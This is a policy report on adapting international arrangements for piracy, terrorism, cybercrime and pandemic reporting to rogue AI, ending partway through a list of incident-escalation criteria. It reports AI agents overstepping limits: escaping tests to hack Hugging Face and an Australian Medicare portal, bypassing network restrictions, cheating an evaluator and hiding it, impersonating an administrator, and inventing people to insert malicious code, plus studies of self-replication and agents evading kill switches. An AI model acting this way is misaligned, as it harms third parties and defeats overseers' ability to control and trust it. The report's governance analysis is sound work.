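# International cooperation against piracy, terrorism, cybercrime and pandemics as a model for responding to rogue AI

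## What a stateless threat is, and what counts as rogue AI

A stateless threat is a danger that crosses borders and that no government commands. Pirates, terrorist networks, criminal hackers and infectious diseases are familiar examples, and states have built international arrangements against all four. The law of the sea allows any state's warships to seize a pirate vessel on the high seas. In 2001 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists safe haven. The Budapest Convention, also of 2001, requires its parties to outlaw a common list of computer crimes and gives their police channels for preserving and exchanging electronic evidence. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a 2005 treaty, require states to report outbreaks to the World Health Organization.

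In 2026 AI became a candidate for the same list. That July, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, several companies reported that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating computers themselves) had "gone rogue" during tests. The older arrangements were meant to make up for the weakness of ordinary diplomacy and policing against an opponent without a government, and whether they could help with AI depends partly on that purpose.

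### Why stateless threats are awkward for states

Most tools of international relations are designed for dealing with governments. A government can sign a ceasefire, and it has trade, territory and officials that other governments can threaten. A state is also legally responsible for what its own organs do and for what other people do on its instructions or under its control, and an injured state can demand compensation. A pirate crew has no diplomatic representatives, and a virus cannot be threatened. The government on whose territory the threat starts may be too weak to stop it or may not know about it.

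Police would be the obvious alternative, but their powers stop at the border. International lawyers distinguish between whose law applies and who may enforce it. Several states' laws can apply to the same act. For example, an AI agent running in an Irish data center for an American company might damage a hospital's computers in Brazil. Ireland can apply its law because the conduct took place on its territory, the United States because the company is American, and Brazil because the damage occurred there. Because the AI has no nationality, states can use nationality as a basis for applying their law only to the people and companies around it.

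Enforcement is much narrower. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, dealt with both questions in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight Turks. When the steamer reached Constantinople, Turkey put a French officer on trial, and the court allowed it because the effects had fallen on a Turkish ship. The same judgment held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try an officer who had come into its port, in other words, but could not have sent police to France to fetch him. (Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea and left the general rule alone.)

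Nobody owns the high seas, so a ship there is subject to the law of its flag state, the state where it is registered. Normally only that state may stop and board the ship, though other states have long been allowed to do so in cases of piracy. No comparable register assigns an AI system to a state.

States usually get around these limits by consent. A coastal state can let a foreign navy into its waters, and a government can invite foreign investigators in. Many treaties amount to consent given in advance. Consent works well when both governments want the same result, but much less well when the host suspects the visitors want something else.

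The Security Council can override a refusal. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council first determines that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, which every member state must carry out. The Charter's examples include cutting economic relations and interrupting radio "and other means of communication". If those measures are inadequate, the Council can authorize force. The Charter doesn't require the threat to come from a government, so an AI could in principle qualify. The practical limit is the vote, which needs the support of nine of the fifteen members and can be blocked by any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Without the Council's authorization or the host's consent, a state may use force abroad only in self-defence against an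 armed attack, and governments disagree over when an attack by a non-state group is enough.

### Rogue AI and three test cases

A rogue AI is an AI system that its developer and operator do not reliably control and that pursues aims they did not authorize. A chatbot that writes scam letters for a fraudster is not rogue, because its operator wants the letters. A government's hacking agent that attacks its assigned target is not rogue either, because the attack is an act of the state. Either system could become rogue if it went beyond its task and its operator could not stop it. Criminals and states both have reasons to build autonomous hacking agents, so this is one plausible way for rogue AI to emerge.

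An AI pursues an aim if its actions keep steering towards some result when obstacles come up. This need not imply an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the relevant capabilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness. Somebody might deliberately instruct an AI to survive on its own and then abandon it. The definition of rogue AI fits this case badly because a person authorized the aim, but the states that had to respond would face much the same problem, except that there would be someone to prosecute.

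Official documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", and they do not agree on it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the phrase appears in a California statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, without an actionable, shared understanding of what it denotes. The differences are large:

- The Senate bill, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe it, covers an AI that behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight, among other things.
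- Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves require that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome.
- Bengio and colleagues set the bar highest. They reserve the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
- For the UN's scientific panel on AI, control is lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts autonomously.

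The agents that broke into companies in 2026 would all count as cases of loss of control under the Senate bill's definition, but none would under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the agents' operators regained control. The UN panel's definition depends on reliability, so states could disagree about whether it covers an agent that its operator stopped only after the damage. A treaty that required states to report "loss of control" would cover quite different events depending on which definition the drafters used.

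Asking who can switch the AI off is more useful for judging what states could do. In the known-owner case, an AI agent runs on its developer's or a customer's machines and harms systems abroad. States can find the responsible company, and the company can shut the agent down itself. States then face the fairly ordinary legal problem of getting information and a remedy from a company in another country.

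In the no-operator case, a copy of an AI runs on rented or stolen servers in several countries with no person in charge of it. Each server is on some state's territory, and that state can order it shut down if somebody finds it and the government is willing, but no single order covers all the servers.

In the self-sustaining case, many copies of the AI obtain their own money and computers and replace the copies they lose. Shutting down one server then achieves little unless the others are shut down at about the same time or states cut off the resources the copies depend on.

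### What had happened by December 2026

The case where the owner is known has occurred several times. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also hacked companies, after mistakenly being given internet access during tests. In the clearest cross-border instance, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

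Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes two further incidents. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, partly under an account name that imitated the administrator's. An agent being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. An agent's known owner can therefore be a state body, and the injured party then has a government to complain to.

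These agents seem to have pursued aims that nobody had authorized, and so to have met the definition for as long as the OpenAI episode lasted, although one could say that they only chose forbidden means of solving the cybersecurity problems their operators had set. The UN panel's summary of the episode, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, records that the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps.

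By December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI that had no operator or that sustained itself. The evidence on whether such a case is possible shifted during the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In tests that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, two models did well at obtaining compute (the chips and data centers on which AI runs) but unevenly on the other steps. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Bengio and colleagues considered the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence large.

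Part of that assessment is out of date. It was based on agents that could reliably finish tasks of about half an hour, whereas by late 2026 the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The summer's incidents also involved stolen credentials and invented identities, which are directly relevant to the steps that models had failed. No agent in those incidents paid for its own servers or kept running after its operator had shut it down.

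The most direct recent treatment is *Sovereign Agents*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) summarizes its argument, but is an AI-written blog post and so a weak source. *Sovereign Agents* distinguishes a "persistent" agent, which runs outside human control but has a fixed goal, from a "sovereign" one, which pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) more simply contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop. A minimally sovereign agent can keep itself hosted and revise its own goals. Further abilities, including acquiring resources and growing a population of copies, bring it close to being self-sustaining. The CNAS researchers hedge on timing: "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon."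 According to Hermes, this summer's episodes were narrow and had fixed goals. They are evidence for some of the abilities a sovereign agent would need, but nobody has yet shown all of them together.

The lack of a confirmed case is also less reassuring than it sounds. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Poor detection could easily miss a copy running quietly on rented servers.

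### The dispute over the word "rogue"

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel gives its view of the summer's events in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, treats the OpenAI incident as a warning mainly because it combined, in a real system, the three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long named. These are a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel is more concerned that the way companies now train agents can leave them with goals nobody gave them, and willing to knowingly break safety rules and hide it, a problem that fixing the flaw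 in the test environment does not solve.

The panel does not predict severe loss of control, or estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. Experts disagree on both. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time.

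Critics object to the word "rogue". Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. The most obvious of these is the responsibility of companies. The word suggests an agent that escaped its makers' control through no fault of theirs, and the record of 2026 does not support that. Anthropic's and Meta's agents had internet access because someone had made a mistake. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki takeover for many months before it became public. The panel itself says that the default interpretation of the Hugging Face breach is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Daryl Flack, a security consultant quoted by the International Bar Association, attributes such lapses to treating anything that slows development as a barrier to innovation, which leaves security and accountability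 to be dealt with afterwards.

The critics have the stronger argument when the agent has a known owner. A company chose to run the agent, chose its safeguards and could stop it, so a government that treated the agent as a sort of pirate would let the company escape responsibility. The argument weakens as the owner's connection to the agent does. A company may still owe compensation for a copy that escaped two years ago, but suing the company does not switch the copy off. The two positions are also compatible in practice. According to Hermes, the CNAS researchers, who worry most about agents without an owner, also want Congress to make those who release them liable for the harm.

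### Where AI may differ from the precedents

When a navy arrests a pirate, there is one fewer pirate, but an AI can be copied, and deleting one copy leaves the rest as capable as before. Disease is a closer precedent than piracy in this respect, and computer worms are closer still. Hermes reports that the CNAS researchers use the Conficker Working Group, in which companies worked together against a worm in 2009, as their template. Unlike a worm, which repeats what its author wrote, a capable agent can change its approach when defenders block it.

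A rogue AI also acts fast, and may have moved through several networks before an official in one country has found the right counterpart in another. Arrangements that give governments days to consult may be adequate for a hijacked ship but too slow to help against a rogue AI.

When a rogue AI has no human operator, there may be nobody to arrest, whereas terrorists and hackers can be caught even if they hide. Extradition, trial and prison all require a person, and so does most deterrence, because it relies on the other side having something to fear.

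AI depends on hardware. The most capable models need specialized chips, a lot of electricity and a network connection, all of which somebody owns. This gives states leverage that they lack against an ideology or an airborne virus, but it also creates a legal difficulty. Piracy law developed for waters that belong to no state, whereas almost every data center is on some state's territory, so intervening would nearly always raise the question of that state's consent.

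Finally, the systems come from companies in powerful states. The navies off Somalia acted in the waters of a country too weak to police its waters or keep foreign ships out. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can refuse consent, enforce that refusal, and veto any Security Council resolution that would override it.

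## How the International Health Regulations make states report outbreaks

Governments cannot act together against a danger that only one of them knows about, and the one that knows often has reasons not to tell the others. Of the arrangements against stateless threats, the International Health Regulations contain the most developed attempt to solve this problem. They have 197 parties, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs the system. WHO learns of roughly 300 potentially serious events a year through it, but the system has worked much less well in the worst outbreaks.

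### How the old rules failed over SARS

The International Health Regulations (IHR) of 1969 covered only six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments therefore had no duty to report a new disease.

People in Guangdong, in southern China, were falling ill with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) by November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until 11 February 2003, when rumours were already circulating by e-mail and on disease-alert services. Officials still hid cases in Beijing's military hospitals until an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the press in April. The virus infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. China's early silence did not breach the International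 Health Regulations, because SARS was a new disease and was not on the list of diseases that states had to report.

WHO's member states had called for the revision in 1995, and SARS gave them a reason to finish it. The World Health Assembly, their annual meeting, adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. States must now report any event that might become an international emergency, including a chemical or radiological one. WHO may also act on information from sources other than governments.

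### From a clinic to Geneva

Every state designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries and sends urgent messages to a matching contact point at WHO, so both sides know whom to call during an outbreak. The system is weaker in some countries because the office cannot notify WHO until a minister approves.

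Officials decide what to notify with the help of Annex 2, a one-page flow chart. An event can enter it by three routes:

- The state must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype.
- For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, officials must always work through four questions.
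- They must work through the same questions for any other event of potential international concern, even if they do not know its cause.

According to PAHO, officials ask whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and whether it carries a significant risk of leading governments to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must report the event.

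The short list of diseases follows the same logic. Annex 2 describes any case of these diseases as unusual or unexpected and potentially serious, which in effect answers two of the questions in advance. A state does not have to show that the patient has infected anyone else. The question about restrictions is odder, because it makes other governments' likely reaction, even an excessive one, a reason to tell them about the outbreak.

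The questions contain no numerical thresholds. The official guidance, *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*, breaks them into smaller questions, such as whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population. The guidance is not binding, and two competent officials could reach different answers.

States also have longer than the well-known 24 hours to notify WHO. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains that the 24 hours start only after that assessment. This gives states about three days from when the report reaches the capital. Local clinics and regional offices must pass information on "immediately", with no fixed number of hours. An official who would rather not notify can also keep assessing. The amended IHR partly address this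 by providing that a state with too little information to complete Annex 2 should consult WHO anyway.

### The Wuhan cluster as a worked example

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, published a notice about 27 cases of viral pneumonia. Seven patients were severely ill, and many cases had links to one seafood market. The commission had not identified the cause and reported no clear evidence of spread between people. An official who applied Annex 2 that day would have had roughly this to go on:

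| Question | Evidence on 31 December 2019 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Seven of 27 patients severely ill, cause unknown, no reported deaths | Probably yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | A cluster around one market with no identified cause | Yes |
| Significant risk of international spread? | No known cases abroad and no clear human-to-human spread, but a large city with international flights | Arguable |
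| Significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS, a similar illness, had led to travel warnings and restrictions | Yes |

Even if officials had answered no to the questions about seriousness and spread, the state would still have had to notify the WHO. This duty applied even if the virus had not been identified and no one had died.

Whether the event was unusual is a little easier to judge with hindsight. Hospitals see many cases of winter pneumonia whose cause they never establish, and these cases stood out because of their link to the market. States have since removed some of that doubt. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the 2024 amendments, shows that Annex 2 now expressly mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. States must put such a cluster through the four questions, but it is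 not automatically notifiable.

### When the government has not reported

WHO scans news, websites and other open sources, and Article 9 of the IHR lets it use what it finds without waiting for a report from a state's focal point. PAHO (2023) reports that in an average month about 60,000 scanned items lead to around 35 new events. States must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about evidence of a risk outside their own territory, such as an infected traveller who arrives from abroad. This helps when the country where an outbreak starts is not the first to recognize it.

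When WHO receives an outside report, it must consult the state concerned and ask for verification before acting on the report. The state has 24 hours to reply with whatever public health information it has. WHO then offers to help with the assessment. If the state declines, WHO should share what it knows with other governments when the size of the risk justifies it. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision.

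The regulations protect informants less than they protect governments that report their own outbreaks. WHO normally makes an outside report available to states and can keep the source confidential only where there is good reason. It generally cannot pass a government's own notification on to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few other conditions. The drafters evidently thought that governments would report more readily if their notifications did not become public at once.

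The director-general of WHO decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He or she consults the affected state and convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by that state. The state can argue its case but cannot have the meeting postponed. Neither the state nor the committee can veto the director-general's decision. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

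A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening, quarantine and travel. They expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the World Health Assembly resolution that contains the latest IHR amendments, defines these recommendations as "non-binding advice". The legal duties in the IHR are thus stronger for reporting an outbreak than for responding to one.

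PAHO counts 4,861 events and seven emergency declarations between 2007 and 2022, or about one declaration for every 700 events. An eighth followed in August 2024, again for mpox. Most of the system's work is therefore screening out events that turn out not to need an international response. There is little public evidence on how many serious events it misses.

### Ebola and COVID-19

The West African Ebola epidemic exposed two separate failures, one of them in detection. The first known patient, a small boy in rural Guinea, died in December 2013, but a laboratory identified the virus only in March 2014. Guinea then notified WHO within days. The IHR require every state to build a minimum capacity to find and assess outbreaks, originally by 2012, yet by late 2014 only 64 states had told WHO that they met the standard.

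WHO was responsible for the other failure, and a faster notification rule would not have helped with either one. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after Guinea's notification. The virus had killed more than 900 people by then, and it eventually killed more than 11,000. In internal e-mails from June, which the Associated Press published in 2015, officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected governments and damage their economies. An independent panel that WHO commissioned called the delay unjustifiable.

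COVID-19 tested the reporting rules more directly. WHO's office in China found the Wuhan notice on the commission's website on 31 December, so the first information came from WHO's monitoring rather than from a notification by Beijing. WHO asked for verification on 1 January 2020, and China supplied details of 44 cases on 3 January. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

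The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. Tedros reconvened it on 30 January and declared one that day, 30 days after the Wuhan notice. By then China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had found infections.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reviewed these events in 2021. It thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments chose to wait and see even after the declaration. That finding weakens the case for blaming the delay in Geneva. Eight more days of warning would have helped governments a good deal if they had used them, but few seem likely to have done so.

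The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. A separate committee that reviewed the IHR the same year put more of the blame on states that had ignored the existing rules or only partly applied them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the regulations, because better drafting could give WHO more powers but would do much less about governments that ignore their existing obligations.

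### Why governments under-report

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, as the regulations require. The next day, before WHO had named the variant Omicron, Britain announced a halt to flights from six southern African countries. The United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

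A health minister elsewhere could conclude that it is better not to report an outbreak. A report is likely to bring losses in trade and tourism within days. Silence may do the country no harm if the outbreak dies out by itself, and if it doesn't, other countries bear much of the harm from the delay. The minister may also be unsure, and waiting for one more laboratory result feels responsible.

The IHR do little to counter a state's reasons for not reporting an outbreak. They set no fine or other penalty for a state that fails to report. WHO has no right of inspection, so it can send a team only if the government agrees. Two states can take a dispute to binding arbitration only if both have accepted it.

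The rule meant to protect states that report outbreaks early is just as weak. A government may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive alternative would be enough. If the measures seriously disrupt travel or trade, the government must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. During the Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's members went beyond its recommendations.

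But those governments can point out that closed borders helped Australia and New Zealand keep deaths low in 2020, and no health minister wants to give up that option just because the WHO advises it. A general ban on travel restrictions is therefore unlikely to win support. Compensating states for the losses they suffer after reporting early could also encourage them to report, but the IHR contain no such scheme.

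The chance that the news will come out anyway does push governments towards reporting. When WHO can learn of an outbreak from a website or a foreign hospital, a government that stays silent may gain only a few days, and then has to explain why it did not report. Nobody has measured this effect well. It was not enough to make China notify WHO promptly in December 2019, although WHO learned of the outbreak anyway.

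### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

The United States began the latest round of reform in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. Other states added their own, more than 300 in all, and the Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. Besides the changes to Annex 2 and to WHO's sharing of information, the amendments:

- create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems;
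- require each state to have a national authority that coordinates its implementation of the IHR;
- commit WHO to removing barriers to fair access to vaccines and other health products, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding;
- establish a committee of states to help with implementation.

The committee comes closest to enforcing compliance, but its mandate describes it as consultative and "non-punitive". The United States and the European Union had wanted more pressure on states to comply. Negotiators also dropped an intermediate alert for events that fall short of an emergency. States did not give WHO the power to publish without a government's approval or to investigate at short notice, both of which the Independent Panel had asked for in 2021. The panel's *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) still calls the improvements significant and credits them with strengthening the detection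 of threats.

An amendment to the IHR binds every party that does not reject it in time. The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said that they needed parliamentary approval first and would then withdraw their rejections. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mainly on grounds of sovereignty. The United States, which had started the reform, also left WHO in January 2026. It is unclear how a declared pandemic emergency would affect states that never accepted the category.

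Alongside the amendments, states negotiated a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but in December 2026 it did not yet bind any state, because states cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) (WHO, 2026). The annex is to settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what they receive in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation.

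The dispute is over which of these promises will be binding. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, argues that the annex cannot oblige states to share samples while leaving the companies that use them free to opt out of sharing benefits. Governments with large pharmaceutical industries have generally been more worried that strict conditions would slow research and keep companies away. Sharing a pathogen early, like reporting an outbreak early, burdens one country for the benefit of others, and after COVID-19 many developing countries want a written guarantee of what they will receive in return.

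The negotiators did not finish by the Assembly of May 2026, which gave them another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they still had not agreed on what a state must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, or how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. In November, governments recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

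### What does not depend on biology

The reporting procedure at the centre of the IHR would work for other threats, though much of the rest is about rats, ships and vaccination certificates. Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, cites the IHR, along with treaties on nuclear accidents and cybercrime, as a model for AI. Truby argues that governments save time in a crisis if they have already agreed on triggers, coordinators and communication channels. Annex 2 supports this on reporting. Its four questions replace an open-ended debate about whether an event is serious enough to report, and they work when nobody yet knows the cause. Truby wants the same for AI, so that governments could raise the alarm when they merely suspect that an AI is involved. There is more reason for caution about whether governments would then act, since in February 2020 an agreed trigger for an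 alarm did not make them respond to it.

The list of diseases that states must always report may be the most useful feature to copy. States must report even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for proof of wider harm would waste the time when containment is easiest. The AI equivalent might be a model that has copied itself to a server outside its developer's control, whether or not it has done any damage. Different observers must be able to recognize the listed events in the same way. Laboratories can test for smallpox, but official documents still define "loss of control" differently, so a list of concrete technical events would probably work better than a general duty to report loss of control.

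Accepting reports from outside sources matters even more when the government with jurisdiction may be the last to learn of the problem. If a copy of an AI is running on rented servers without an operator, there is no owner to report it, and the host state may not know it is there. The first evidence could come from a cloud provider, a security researcher or a victim in another country. Article 9 shows how an international body could use such a tip without first proving it, by asking the host government about it and expecting an answer within a day.

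## How governments learn of AI incidents that cross borders

The International Health Regulations require governments to tell one another what their hospitals and laboratories find, but no treaty does the same for AI. In the best-documented cross-border incident so far, an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website. The government learned of the break-in from an e-mail that the company sent to a public inbox 84 days later.

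### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal that belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It also read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

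| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of billions of earlier training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
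| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public |

The entry for 22 September is the least certain because it relies on a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), for what the Guardian reported. At a press conference in New York, Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had written to "just the public mailbox" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

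The Australian government announced the break-in 98 days after it happened. For the first 55 days, OpenAI had no record of what its agent had done. The company then waited 29 days to tell the government, which took another 14 to make the information public. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the announcement forward by about four weeks. Only closer monitoring of the agent or the portal could have shortened the first 55 days.

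According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it stayed silent for a month because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Health officials make the same mistake when they wait for one more laboratory result. OpenAI apologized for both the intrusion and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

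The delay inside the government had a different cause. The message described a "security vulnerability", and the cybersecurity staff treated it as one. They checked that the flaw was real, began to fix it and told their technical superiors. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), later found that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking but made nobody responsible for recognizing a novel incident. Staff were unsure how new it was, so nobody considered the wider implications early. They might have handled a quicker e-mail from OpenAI to the same inbox in the same way.

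### Which laws require a report

Most laws on cyber incidents require the organization that was attacked to report it. Services Australia could not report this attack because it did not know about it. Two newer laws require AI developers to report incidents instead.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its result. The AI must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
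- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for most other harm. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

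The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet the Act's definition, since the agent read some files, left a small one behind and disrupted nothing. The five-day rule comes closest to covering it but doesn't specify how serious a breach must be. Even if the rule applied, OpenAI would have had to notify the EU, and the Act doesn't require the EU to inform the Australian government.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI says that its models entered the Australian sites during internal training and evaluation, so it could argue that the Act did not apply at all. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent operating on the open internet seems to be in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation,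 and nobody intended this agent to break into a government server. The exemption's wording therefore favours the companies, though its purpose favours the Commission, because lawmakers wanted to protect experiments that do not affect outsiders.

The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether EU rules cover the testing of AI models. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over break-ins by their agents during tests. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers thought that the research exemption put such testing outside the Commission's reach. If those lawyers are right, the EU's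 reporting rules don't cover testing, where most of the known break-ins happened.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to events on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident that harmed no one only if a model deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

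None of these fits the Medicare case. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around an Australian website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI. The law also has no procedure for passing reports to foreign governments, so an Australian minister would have had to rely on officials in Sacramento or Washington choosing to share one.

On 10 November, the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, with legislation planned for 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). PM&C had recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of both "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents caused by agents. Such a rule would cover a repeat of the June breach whether or not it did any damage. Australia can probably enforce its law against a company that wants to do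 business there. A poorer country with the same law would have less leverage over a developer and would also be less likely to discover an intrusion by itself.

### A test of the triggers

The most systematic look at what should trigger a report comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They borrowed from rules on disease, finance, aviation and nuclear safety to build a flow chart for deciding which AI incidents other countries need to know about. It has eight criteria:

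1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Does the incident belong to a short list that always warrants escalation, namely help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
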